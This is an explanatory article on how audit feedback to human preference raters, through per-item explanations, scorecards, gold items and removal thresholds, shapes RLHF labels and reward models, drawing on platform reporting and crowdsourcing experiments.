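# Audit feedback to preference raters and how it changes their labels

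## How preference labels are reviewed and what raters are told

Audit feedback is what a company tells its raters about the results of checks on their work. Raters, whom some companies call annotators, labelers or contributors, are people paid to judge AI responses. Most often, a rater reads a prompt and two responses and records which response is better. The developer of the AI system trains on large numbers of these records. Raters get tired, misread and disagree, so companies have someone, usually a more senior rater, check part of their work. The feedback may be a written explanation, a score, or notice that the rater is no longer needed on a project.

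Companies give raters audit feedback to make preference labels more accurate. The feedback can also make raters agree more with their reviewers without making the labels more accurate, and the two effects are hard to tell apart when labels are checked only against a reviewer's opinion.

### From one comparison to a reward model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain to a child, in two sentences, why the sky turns red at sunset. Response A is correct and plain, and uses two sentences. Response B is also correct, and warmer, but is six sentences long. The rater likes the warmth and picks B. The record "B is better than A" is a preference label. Some projects also ask how much better, on a short scale. The rater is supposed to choose by the guideline, the project's written rules on what makes a response better, which might put accuracy first, then following the user's instructions, then tone.

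Developers use these labels to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and produces a single number, the response's score. The usual method rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the two scores. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

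Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted probability of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible by minimising −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the response the rater chose.

Suppose the reward model already scores A one point above B. A label for A gives a loss of 0.31 and widens the gap slightly, because it agrees with the model's ranking. A label for B gives a loss of 1.31 and pushes the gap the other way about 2.7 times as strongly. If A is the better response, a mistaken label at that point in training therefore has a larger effect on the scores than a correct one.

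Over many labels on similar pairs, the score gap settles where the formula reproduces the split among raters, which is near 1 if 73% choose A and near 2.2 if 90% do. When audit feedback leads more raters to choose A, the reward model learns a wider gap. The gap is the same whether those raters now notice something they used to miss or have only worked out which answer passes review. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, so a wider gap has a stronger effect on how the chatbot writes.

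### One label on its way through review

The rater who picked B submits the label, often with a written reason. Outlier, a large rating platform owned by the data company Scale AI, requires one. Under its general instructions, quoted in La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*, contributors read the conversation so far, evaluate two models' responses to the same prompt, decide which is better and justify the decision. The written reason lets a reviewer distinguish a rater who never counted the sentences from one who counted them and thought warmth mattered more.

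A project may check every label or only a sample, and some projects use an AI model as the reviewer. If this label is checked, the reviewer reads the pair and the rater's choice and reason, then decides whether the label follows the guideline. The reviewer rejects this label because the user asked for two sentences.

What happens next differs between companies, and few publish their steps. One that does is Kognic, which makes software that annotators use to mark objects in camera images and three-dimensional scans. This work is not preference rating, so it shows how a review loop can run but not how chatbot raters experience one. In Kognic's *Feedback overview*, the reviewer accepts or rejects each task according to the guideline. Accepted tasks go to the client, and rejected ones return, where possible, to the original annotator, who makes the corrections, replies to the comments and resubmits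 the task until the reviewer accepts it. Reviewers can leave correction requests, which the annotator must act on, or advice, which the annotator need only read. They can also fix small errors themselves to avoid another round.

Two features of that loop limit what an annotator learns. First, Kognic does not yet send annotators feedback on accepted tasks, though it plans to. An annotator whose work passes doesn't hear about a reviewer's useful tip, or that the reviewer thought the work only just good enough, and may learn nothing from small errors the reviewer fixes without comment. Second, Kognic asks reviewers to phrase feedback as a personal opinion that might be debatable. The annotator can reply and argue, but the task stays in the loop until the reviewer is satisfied, so the opinion is in effect binding.

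The same loop has a further weakness when applied to preference labels. An annotator who missed a parked car has to look at the image again to draw the box, but the rater of the sunset pair can just switch from B to A without agreeing with the change or even understanding the reason for it. A resubmitted label that matches the reviewer's is very weak evidence that the rater learned anything. If the project also asks for a rewritten reason, that is better evidence.

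When a reviewer rejects a label, the platform adds the rejection to the rater's record. For example, a rater with 41 of 50 audited labels accepted has a score of 82%. The rater then judges the next pair knowing that a reviewer rejected the last warm, overly long response they chose. Depending on the platform, the score may also affect how many pairs the rater receives.

### Explanations, scorecards and removal thresholds

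Audit feedback comes in three forms, and companies commonly combine them. A per-item explanation gives the reason for the verdict on one label. A scorecard is a running summary of a rater's audit results, usually the share of labels that reviewers accepted. A removal threshold is the score below which the rater loses access to a project.

| | Per-item explanation | Scorecard | Removal threshold |
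|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After the check on one label, from seconds to weeks later | Continuous, or at intervals, as checks accumulate | Acts as a warning from the day the rater hears of it, and as a penalty once |
| Detail | The disputed label and the reason | A percentage or grade, typically without reasons | Pass or fail |
| Source | The reviewer, or a text that the project team prepared in advance | The platform's tally of many verdicts | Whoever runs the project and sets the line |
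| Consequence | The rater may have to redo the label, and may judge similar pairs differently | Varies: nothing, or a change in pay or in the supply of tasks | Loss of the work |

Of the three forms of feedback, only the explanation contains information a rater could use to judge better. For example, a rater who reads "The user asked for two sentences, and the guideline ranks instructions above tone" can apply that to the next pair. A score that falls from 84% to 82% shows the rater that something went wrong, but not what. A threshold gives the rater a reason to care about the score but doesn't help them raise it. Scores can still be useful, since a rater who has been skimming may need motivation more than instruction. But a company's report that labels improved after it introduced "feedback" is of little use unless the report specifies which form.

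Prompt feedback matters especially for explanations. A minute after labeling the sunset pair, a rater still remembers hesitating over the length. Three weeks and several hundred pairs later, the rater has to reconstruct the judgment from the text and may have repeated the mistake many times.

### Gold items

A gold item is an item whose answer the project team set in advance. The platform mixes it into the ordinary queue, or puts it in a training module, and compares the rater's label with the stored answer. This check doesn't need a reviewer, so the result can arrive immediately and every rater faces the same standard.

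Reviewers judge a rater's real work after it is done. They usually see the rater's choice and the reason for it, so a good reason can change a reviewer's mind, but a confidently stated one can also lead the reviewer to pass a poor label. A gold answer is fixed in advance, so a rater who disagrees with it fails the item, even if their argument is better than that of the person who wrote the answer.

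Teams can use gold items to test raters or to teach them, but the two uses interfere. For a test, the team must hide which items are gold and what their answers are. Once it reveals and explains an answer to teach a rater, the item can no longer test that rater or anyone the rater talks to. Gold items work much better when one response contains a plain factual error, because the team can safely fix the answer. When both responses are correct and differ in manner, the fixed answer may reflect only the taste of whoever wrote it, just as a reviewer's verdict on the pair may reflect only the reviewer's taste.

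Gold items can hardly be used in some current tasks. A Spanish mathematician who works for Outlier told La Nación that contributors often get a topic and write the prompt themselves. The model then produces two responses, at least one of which must contain an error. The contributor rates each on the project's criteria, such as whether it follows instructions, whether the information is correct, and whether the register and format are suitable, and picks a winner. Because the contributor writes the prompt, nobody can store an answer in advance, so a later reviewer has to do any checking. The reviewer can verify the required error, but when both responses are flawed, choosing between them still means weighing one fault against another.

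### Current practice, as far as outsiders can see it

Most vendors' rules are confidential. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, writes that workers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements when they accept a task, that projects carry nicknames instead of client names, and that big technology companies usually do not disclose which data-work firms they use. Public knowledge of how companies review preference labels therefore comes from the appendices of research papers, leaked documents and workers' accounts. Each has a bias. Appendices describe the procedure researchers designed, often for a single project. Leaked documents give the rules without showing whether reviewers followed them. Workers can describe what happened, but those who talk to journalists and researchers are not a random sample, and people who have just lost their income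 are more likely to talk.

*Surveillance at scale* is the largest recent account of one platform. DiPLab, an academic group that studies the labor behind AI, and Reversing.Works, a technical team that reverse-engineers work platforms, published it on 15 October 2026. They studied 35 European contributors to Outlier in 12 countries through interviews and records of the network traffic from the contributors' computers. According to La Nación, more than half were under 30 and nearly all had a degree. Their average income from the platform was 1,214 euros a month, and many drew between 70% and 100% of their earnings from it, so a removal threshold threatens most of their income.

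The study's findings on task allocation bear more closely on feedback than its findings on tracking. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) reports that an automated system assigns tasks using data about workers' performance and behaviour. Outlier releases work in batches that many contributors see at once, and the first to click gets the task. Contributors are not paid for waiting. Tasks usually have a limit of around twenty minutes, and contributors who exceeded it received half pay. A former contributor, under the pseudonym Clara, said she rushed through each task because others would otherwise take the next one.

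Under those conditions, a contributor who stops to study a reviewer's careful explanation is probably giving up money, unless the platform pays for reading time. Bonuses have the same effect. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reported that Thomas Le Bonniec, the study's lead author, cited interviews with workers who described payments of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Even without sleep, that allows about seven minutes a task, so the offer must have been for tasks much shorter than the twenty-minute kind, or else it encouraged people to skim.

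*AI Workers' rights litigation*, a conference abstract by Le Bonniec and Casilli, almost certainly describes an earlier stage of the same project, though it does not name the platform. It lists 30 planned interviews, more than 50 internal training documents and several worker complaints from California. It also gives grading as one of the purposes for which the platform collects personal data, so the platform grades its raters. The published findings do not include pass marks, the share of labels that reviewers check or sample explanations. According to the abstract, the project aimed to prepare strategic litigation. The findings may still be right, but the researchers were looking for breaches of data-protection law and had less reason to record a review process that worked well. A sample of 35 out of more than 900,000 registered contributors also cannot show how common any practice is.

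Scale AI rejected the study's claims as "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement carried on 28 October by The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. The company said that it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential project information and pay people accurately. It added that contributors know their rates before they accept a task, and that on projects that record screen activity, they opt in and turn on the recorder themselves. The statement does not address how review scores affect a contributor's supply of tasks.

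The public contract terms allow removal without any threshold. According to Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, which summarises reporting by Rest of World, Outlier's terms let it put payments on hold while it investigates a task, withhold some or all of a contributor's earnings if it finds a violation, and close an account "immediately without prior notice for any reason". The 2021 terms of Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, had matching provisions. The terms don't show how often the company uses these powers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that the outsourcing companies that manage the human work behind AI face accusations of underpayment and wage theft.

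Conditions elsewhere in the industry look similar, though workers have disclosed little. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert who rated and corrected AI output for a leading laboratory through another broker describes being onboarded without human guidance. The client later sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, four Outlier workers asked the platform for copies of the data it held on them. None received an answer, according to the complaints that the privacy group noyb filed with European regulators on 27 October. noyb has asked the regulators to examine how the platform assigns tasks. Until someone outside the company learns how it does this, a contributor who logs in and finds no work cannot tell whether a reviewer has marked them down or the batch has run out.

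## What a reviewer's correction corrects: mistakes, guideline readings and taste

A reviewer who rejects a preference label may have found a factual mistake or a misreading of the guideline, or may have just preferred the other response. All three look the same on a scorecard, but they differ in what the rater can learn from them and whether the rater has a reason to change their mind.

### Three corrections to one comparison

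Suppose a user asks a chatbot at what temperature water boils in a town at 2,000 metres. Water boils when its vapor pressure equals the surrounding air pressure, which falls with altitude, so the answer is about 93 °C rather than the 100 °C at sea level.

In the simplest version, two responses give the boiling point of water in the mountains. Response A is friendly and gives 100 °C, while response B is terse and gives about 93 °C. The rater remembers 100 from school and picks A, so the reviewer's rejection corrects a mistake. The rater can check the correction against a table or a thermometer instead of trusting the reviewer, and a rater who learns why the boiling point falls with altitude should also get the next question about mountain cooking right. The correction also depends on the guideline putting accuracy above friendliness, but hardly any guideline would do the opposite, so people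 treat the whole correction as factual.

Suppose both responses give the correct temperature, 93 °C. A adds two paragraphs on air pressure and cooking times, while B stops after one sentence. The guideline tells raters to choose the shorter of two correct answers, but the rater picks A. The label is wrong only because of a rule that the project team wrote, and the team could have written the opposite. The rater has misread, forgotten or overruled the guideline, much like the rater who chose six sentences about sunsets for a user who wanted two.

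Finally, suppose both responses give 93 °C in about the same number of words, one warmly and one neutrally, and the guideline has no rule on tone. The rater picks the neutral one, and the reviewer, who likes warmth, rejects the label. This is a correction of taste, because nothing the rater could have looked up would have led to the reviewer's choice. The pair is a contestable item, meaning that informed people who follow the guideline can still disagree about it. The rater can learn only this reviewer's taste from the rejection, or the project's taste if the two happen to match.

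Researchers who sort disagreements between raters often use two categories. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as inattention and unclear guidelines, from signal, which arises when a task draws on raters' own beliefs and experience. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise separates logical inconsistencies, which it treats as annotation errors, from subjective ambiguity. Audit feedback needs a separate category for guideline readings. A reviewer can fix a mistake by explaining the fact to one rater, but if thirty raters misread the same sentence of the guideline, the team should probably rewrite the sentence.

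### Where misreading shades into taste

Even a clearly written guideline may not settle which of two responses is better. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that a general principle does not determine which features of a case matter, or how much weight the principle has against others, so somebody has to interpret it each time. Suppose the guideline in the boiling-water case asks for brevity and also for answers that anticipate the user's next question. The second rule favors the long answer, which includes cooking times. If the rater picks that answer and the reviewer rejects it, they are weighing the two rules differently.

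*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a set of principles can apply to a pair of responses. There is consensus when at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, conflict when two principles favour different responses, and indifference when no principle favours either. A reviewer has firm grounds for calling a label a misreading only when there is consensus.

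Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to the test portions of two public preference datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF (its harmlessness part) and PKU-SafeRLHF, with the language model GPT-4o judging which response each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. Where they agreed, the human raters' general preferences went against them in 28.9% of HH-RLHF pairs and 14.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, and Razeghi suggests that they come from misreading or ignoring the text. Neither description quite fits HH-RLHF, because the 21 principles came from a later project and Anthropic had largely let its raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful and harmless. A reviewer who applied the principles afterwards would have rejected more than a quarter of the labels on pairs where the principles agreed, though no rater had misread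 anything. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some of the principles.

Adding rules to a guideline may leave fewer contestable items, but some will remain. A line on tone, for example, would turn the choice between the warm and neutral responses from a matter of taste into a question of reading the guideline correctly. However, Buyl and colleagues point out that new principles reduce indifference but probably create more conflicts, and that more specific principles reduce conflict but cover fewer pairs.

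Raters can also disagree because they interpret a vague word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI system on preference labels.) These raters may all be judging carefully but answering different questions, so the sensible response is to fix the instructions. A real difference in values may instead call for keeping both answers. Showing raters old items again won't expose the problem, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent. To find it, a reviewer needs the rater's written reason, and probably reasons from several raters.

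Ghafouri and colleagues also describe people who have no preference and answer because the task requires it. If two greetings are equally good and the form has no tie option, the rater has to pick one at random. If a reviewer rejects that label and substitutes their own choice, that choice may also be random.

### How many pairs are contestable

No one has a good general figure for how often raters disagree, because it depends on the guideline, but disagreement is common in ordinary preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets. Raters diverged on about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, which had four raters per pair, and on 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. The paper counted a pair as diverging only if raters disagreed about which response was better, and left out pairs where every rater chose a tie or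 a slight preference.

They also sorted small samples by hand according to cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common, at 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Format was a cause in 20% and 32%, underspecified prompts in 20% and 22%, and aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%. Errors in the responses were a cause in 14% and 24%, so some of these pairs had a right answer that one of the raters missed. The three authors who did the sorting agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.59 on both datasets, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. I would treat the shares as rough, although length and format would still be major causes even if the shares were off by a lot.

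A smaller study, *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), gives a higher figure. It asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three participants per prompt. In 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two of the responses. But participants marked the response acceptable in 625 of 963 judgments (65%), and if they had done so at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The result shows that people often find more than one response acceptable, but not that they would disagree about which is best.

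### What raters are for

Whether a rater should accept a correction depends on why the company asked for the rater's judgment. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible reasons in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

On the extension model, raters stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every pair themselves. Raters should choose what they think the designers would choose, and the designers have no reason to keep a label they disagree with.

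On the evidence model, raters give designers independent information about facts, such as whether a dosage is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Designers who ignore this information are as irrational as if they ignored any other good evidence.

On the authority model, raters take part in the decision as representatives of the public, somewhat like a small legislature. Their labels bind the designers, at least partly, because of who the raters are, even when nobody can show that the labels are correct. A single rater lacks this authority, but Coyne thinks a group could have it if its members were a random or representative sample and the designers had agreed to be bound.

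Coyne doesn't discuss reviewers' corrections, but his models have fairly direct consequences for them.

| What raters are for | Correcting a mistake | Correcting a misreading | Correcting taste | What "accuracy" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Accept, since designers presumably want true answers | Accept | Accept if the taste is the designers' and not just the reviewer's | Choosing what the designers would choose |
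| Evidence about facts | Accept if the reviewer has better evidence | Accept the reviewer's account of the question, then answer it independently | Ignore | Matching the facts |
| Evidence about the public's preferences | Accept the fact, then report one's own reaction | As above | Ignore, since the rater's own reaction is the data | Raters' labels divide as the public's would |
| Authority | Accept the fact, then decide again | Accept if the rule is part of the raters' mandate | Refuse | Little, for a single label; the panel can be representative or not |

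Correcting mistakes is legitimate under every model, though for different reasons, while correcting taste is legitimate under only one, and only if the reviewer represents the designers faithfully. A rater who hears "I'd have gone with the warmer one" could reasonably ask whether that is the designers' preference or just the reviewer's.

When the aim is to survey the public's preferences, a rater's factual mistake can be good evidence of what users like. Many users don't know that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, and they might well prefer a friendly answer that gives 100 °C, as a rater who makes the same mistake would. A developer who wants true answers has to ask about truth separately. Coyne similarly recommends dividing the judgment into parts, such as factual accuracy and style, and collecting each under the model that suits it.

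### Hard cases

Suppose the rater correctly picks the 93 °C answer and the reviewer rejects it, sure that water always boils at 100 °C. The rater should object, even if their only job is to extend the designers' judgment. Coyne allows for designers who simply want the facts to be right. For them, the reviewer has gone against the designers' wishes, though the scorecard will still record an error by the rater.

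Mistaken corrections need not be rare. Suppose the rater and the reviewer each find the right answer on 90% of factual pairs and make independent errors. They disagree on 18% of pairs, and the reviewer is wrong in half of those cases. If the reviewer is instead right on 95% of pairs, they disagree on 14%, and the reviewer is right in about two-thirds of those cases. A rejection without a reason is good evidence of a mistake only if the reviewer is clearly better than the rater or spends longer on the item. A rejection with a reason the rater can check is far better evidence.

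When two reviewers disagree, how to resolve it depends on whether the dispute is about a fact, a guideline or taste. If they disagree about a boiling point, someone should look it up. If they disagree about whether the brevity rule covers cooking times, the project team can decide and change the guideline, so that later raters can read the decision instead of learning it from rejected labels. If one reviewer likes a warm tone and the other doesn't, the designers can choose the tone. If the designers have no preference, neither label is more accurate, and the result should be recorded as a tie or a split. If the disagreement isn't resolved, a rater who gets opposite corrections can learn only to guess which reviewer will check the next label.

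Corrections are most troublesome when the rater knows more than the reviewer. Companies recruit doctors and mathematicians as raters because the designers can't judge the answers. Coyne argues that designers have no advantage over raters on questions such as medication dosage, so the evidence model fits. Checking a doctor's label against a generalist's opinion treats the less knowledgeable person as the authority. Another doctor could check the label instead, or the reviewer could ask for a source.

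A rater's relevant knowledge isn't always professional. Chua and colleagues use the question of when Malaysia became independent as an example. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. A reviewer who has 1957 as the stored answer may mark a rater from Sabah wrong for preferring a response built around 1963. The reviewer will see this as correcting a mistake, but the dates aren't in dispute, and the rater may better understand what the user was asking.

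### Can designers define quality as they like?

One objection is that the company owns the chatbot and is entitled to decide what a good answer is. If it wants warmth, warm answers serve its purposes better, and a rater who prefers neutral ones is wrong in the only sense that matters. Coyne accepts much of this. Designers have a reputational interest in how their systems talk to users, and perhaps a free speech interest, which favours the extension model for matters of style. The extension model also keeps responsibility for the system with the people who built it.

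The argument doesn't apply to matters of fact, such as the temperature at which water boils, because designers can't decide those. The designers' right also doesn't automatically pass to every reviewer, who may be a senior rater at a contractor and may never have spoken to them.

The larger difficulty is that companies seldom stick to one approach. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project openly aimed at the researchers' own preferences. But OpenAI also tested applicants on flagging sensitive speech and asked them how well they could identify speech that different groups would find sensitive, which suggests that it wanted independent evidence. The instructions asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, their own view or the community's. In its 2022 project, Anthropic mostly let raters interpret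 the terms for themselves, but it discussed hard cases with them on Slack.

Some of these roles can be combined. A jury, for example, has authority partly because it tends to find the truth. But raters' votes can't have authority of their own if the raters are also used to extend the designers' judgment, because training raters to agree with the designers, overruling them and removing those with minority tastes all destroy the independence that gave their votes authority. A company that corrects raters toward its own taste and then describes the result as what people prefer also shifts responsibility for its choices onto the raters.

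### How often researchers agree with each other

In OpenAI's early work on summaries, a reviewer's judgment became the standard. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that researchers and raters agreed on the best of several summaries of Reddit posts only 38% of the time. The raters liked summaries that copied text from the original, and the researchers did not. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) suggested having more researchers rate the same summaries, to rule out the possibility that a single researcher disagreed with the others.

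In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments" and trained raters to match those judgments. New raters labeled a shared set of pairs and, for some pairs, immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance but warned that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". Raters were to learn the trade-offs through practice and feedback, so corrections had to convey a part of the standard that the team had deliberately left out of the guideline.

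On a set of two-way comparisons, where guessing would give 50%, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points, one standard error), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). These figures suggest that raters matched the researchers' judgments about as well as the researchers matched each other's. The gap between them is within the margin of error, so they don't show that raters were better than researchers at predicting researchers' choices. The labels are preferences between summaries, not chatbot answers, and the 2019 figure isn't comparable because raters then chose among several summaries. The improvement can't be credited to feedback alone, since the team also changed other parts of the process.

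The 73% agreement between researchers matters more for the use of reviewers as a standard. A researcher who worked as a rater on this project and was audited by a colleague could have expected about 27% of their labels to be rejected. If every pair had one right answer and the researchers erred independently, 73% agreement would mean that each found it about 84% of the time. If many pairs had no right answer, differences in taste could produce the same rate. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell mistakes from differences in taste. It also leaves out every comparison on which either person was indifferent, so it probably understates how often the summaries were hard to choose between.

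Researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed with each other. Stiennon and colleagues don't break that figure down by what changed people's minds. One researcher may have pointed out a detail in the post that the other had missed, in which case much of the original disagreement came from mistakes. Or one may have given way on a question of taste. Either way, both could argue their side before the label became final, unlike a rater who receives only a rejection.

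## Evidence that feedback on individual items improves accuracy

When a reviewer explains why a label was rejected, the rater's later labels can improve too. The explanation may clarify a rule or point out something the rater overlooked. Even an explanation that contains nothing new may make the rater slow down, because it shows that somebody reads the labels.

If a reviewer's explanation clarifies a rule, the rater's later labels should improve on pairs that the rule covers, and the improvement should last after the reviews stop. If feedback makes the rater more careful, labels should improve on every kind of pair, including kinds that no reviewer has commented on, but the improvement may fade once the reviews stop. The rater may also just change the rejected label to the reviewer's choice and label later pairs as before. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to test raters on new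 items after the feedback has ended and compare them with raters who got none.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment on whether feedback on individual items makes preference labels more accurate. A brief search for such experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none, though a longer search might, and companies may have run private ones. OpenAI's summary raters got immediate feedback and came to match the researchers 77% of the time, but they had no comparison group. The controlled evidence comes from people who identified birds, classified food, drew boxes around faces or wrote product reviews, often on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

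### Better answers on the spot, little learning afterwards

*Working in Pairs* (2018) reports an experiment in which crowd workers produced significantly better work when they could discuss a task with a peer than when they worked alone. But these discussions had little effect on the workers' results when they later did tasks of the same type by themselves.

Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Short- and Long-Term Effects of Self-Correction*, tested whether people learn from seeing a better worker's answer. On a Japanese crowdsourcing service, 196 workers matched photographs of birds to one of four similar-looking species. After each practice answer, they could answer again. Half of them first saw a high-scoring worker's answer, while the other half saw only their own. Everyone also took a 12-image test before, midway through and after the practice, without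 seeing anyone else's answers.

Workers who saw a good answer became more accurate on the image in front of them, while those who only reconsidered their answer did not. On the tests, only the workers who had seen good answers improved, and they outscored the other group only at the end. Both groups started at around 83%, so neither had much room to improve. The researchers also excluded workers who scored 25% or less on a later test, which is risky because those tests were the outcome they were measuring.

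In a harder version, 191 workers had to say which of four famous artists had painted a picture. Their initial accuracy was about 36%, compared with 25% for guessing. After each attempt, one group saw the correct answer and the other saw a random answer. Seeing the correct answer made a large difference to accuracy on the same painting, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on the later tests, and Kobayashi and colleagues call the learning effect "quite trivial". Workers in both experiments weren't told why an answer was right, so the results apply most closely to raters who see that the reviewer chose B but get no reason.

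Giving people a reason doesn't guarantee learning either. In *LabelAId*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited 34 people to mark curb ramps, missing ramps, obstacles and other features in street images for a project that maps sidewalk accessibility. Seventeen used a tool that predicted when a label was wrong and immediately showed a pop-up with a tip. They could then keep the label, delete it or look at examples of common mistakes.

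The pop-ups made the labels much more accurate. In the pop-up group, 89% of labels were correct, compared with 64% in the other group. Li and colleagues put the improvement at 19.2%. The two groups placed almost the same number of correct labels (1,318 with pop-ups and 1,347 without), but the group without pop-ups also placed 744 wrong ones, compared with 165 in the pop-up group. Curb ramps account for 80% of that difference. One participant described labeling driveways as curb ramps until the tool's examples showed that they didn't count. Many of the other group's mistakes may have been of this kind, in which case most of the improvement came from clarifying one rule.

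Both groups also took a quiz before and after the session, in which they picked out the correct images for each type of feature. The pop-up group gained 1.31 points and the other group 1.35. The quiz may have been too short to detect a difference. Li and colleagues measured better labeling while the tool was running, but they didn't have participants label streets afterwards without it.

The tool's obstacle and surface-problem flags were right only a little over a third of the time. Participants kept their own label in 83% of the obstacle cases and 73% of the surface cases. They could overrule the tool without penalty, unlike a chatbot rater whose reviewer's verdict goes on a scorecard. Some of the gain may also have come from participants taking extra care, since eight of the 17 people with pop-ups felt that an AI was watching them.

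### Corrections from someone who knows more

The best evidence that item feedback can teach people something they use later comes from *Learning from the Crowd* (Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues, 2016). The experiment asked 240 Mechanical Turk workers to look at photographs of 20 meals and tick which of protein, fat, carbohydrate and fiber each ingredient contained. A dietitian had set the correct answers. Workers did five meals without feedback, ten with whatever feedback their group received, and a final five without any. Before feedback, they ticked 76% of the boxes correctly. The table shows the change in that figure, in percentage points, from the first five meals to the last five.

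| Feedback during the middle ten meals | All ingredients | Five ingredients that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| The dietitian's answer, with an explanation | +7.5 | +11.1 |
| Other workers' majority verdict (right or wrong), with an explanation | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| The same verdict, with the number who agreed | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| The most popular answer among other workers | +1.6 | +1.6 |
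| All the other workers' answers and how common each was | +3.0 | +3.0 |

Workers who got the dietitian's corrections improved on meals they hadn't seen before, even after the corrections stopped. The gain was largest on the five ingredients that recurred throughout, including beans, nuts and avocado, so it must have been smaller than 7.5 points on the rest. Some of what workers learned was therefore probably specific, such as that nuts contain carbohydrate. That knowledge is useful, but it wouldn't help with an ingredient the dietitian never mentioned. Preference raters may similarly learn the reviewer's answer to questions about sunsets without learning how to weigh length against detail.

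Workers learned nothing measurable from other workers' verdicts, although these also came with explanations. The majority verdict of five workers was right 81% of the time, barely better than the 76% for workers on their own, and only 63% of the time on nuts. Many of the corrections were therefore wrong, as they would be from a reviewer who is no better than the rater. The expert's greater knowledge probably mattered more than the format of the feedback.

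Seeing the full spread of other workers' answers helped a little, though the gain on the recurring ingredients fell just short of statistical significance. Most mistakes in this task were omissions. One worker remembered that beans contain protein and another remembered the fiber, so a worker who saw both answers could combine them. Seeing only the most popular answer was less useful, because it matched the dietitian's for 45% of the ingredients.

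We can't tell from this experiment how much the explanations contributed, because every worker who saw the dietitian's answer also saw her reasons. Mamykina and colleagues would have needed another group that saw only the answers. They also tested workers within the same job, so the experiment didn't measure whether anyone remembered the corrections a week later.

Worked examples can have a similar effect without any correction. *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared five ways to train people for difficult web searches, and expert examples did best on nearly every measure. A rating project could probably teach some of its guideline by showing raters several well-explained labels before they start. Explaining a rejected label has the advantage of addressing a mistake the rater actually made.

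### More careful work, and who is left doing it

Better knowledge matters less when people know how to do a task but get tired of it. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers draw boxes around every face in photographs containing one to 14 faces. They scored each photograph by how closely the workers' boxes overlapped the correct ones, counting a missed face as zero. Ordinary workers averaged 73.7 out of 100 and were less accurate on photographs with more faces.

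The researchers then tried five standard ways to improve quality, and four of them left the average below 73.7. Paying in proportion to the number of faces gave 69.1, a low base payment with a bonus for correct boxes gave 59.5, and having several workers build on each other's boxes gave 55.6. Splitting crowded photographs into smaller tasks gave 67.5 or 71.7, depending on the method.

Only visible gold raised the average, to 75.5. Visible gold items are gold items that show workers their results after they submit an answer, in this case how many faces they had missed, how well each box fitted, and the correct boxes next to their own. About one photograph in five was a gold item.

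The gain was small, and feedback may not have caused all of it. The basic visible gold versions also warned workers that they could lose future tasks if their accuracy was low, though the researchers didn't block anyone. When they replaced the warning with a bonus for accurate work, the average was 74.7, which was not significantly different. They didn't test visible gold without a warning or a bonus. A redesigned version reached 79.3, but it combined warnings, tiered bonuses, an on-screen running score, more frequent gold items for workers who did badly, and blocking for those who kept failing, so the effect of each part can't be separated. Blocking also raises the average even if the remaining workers learn nothing.

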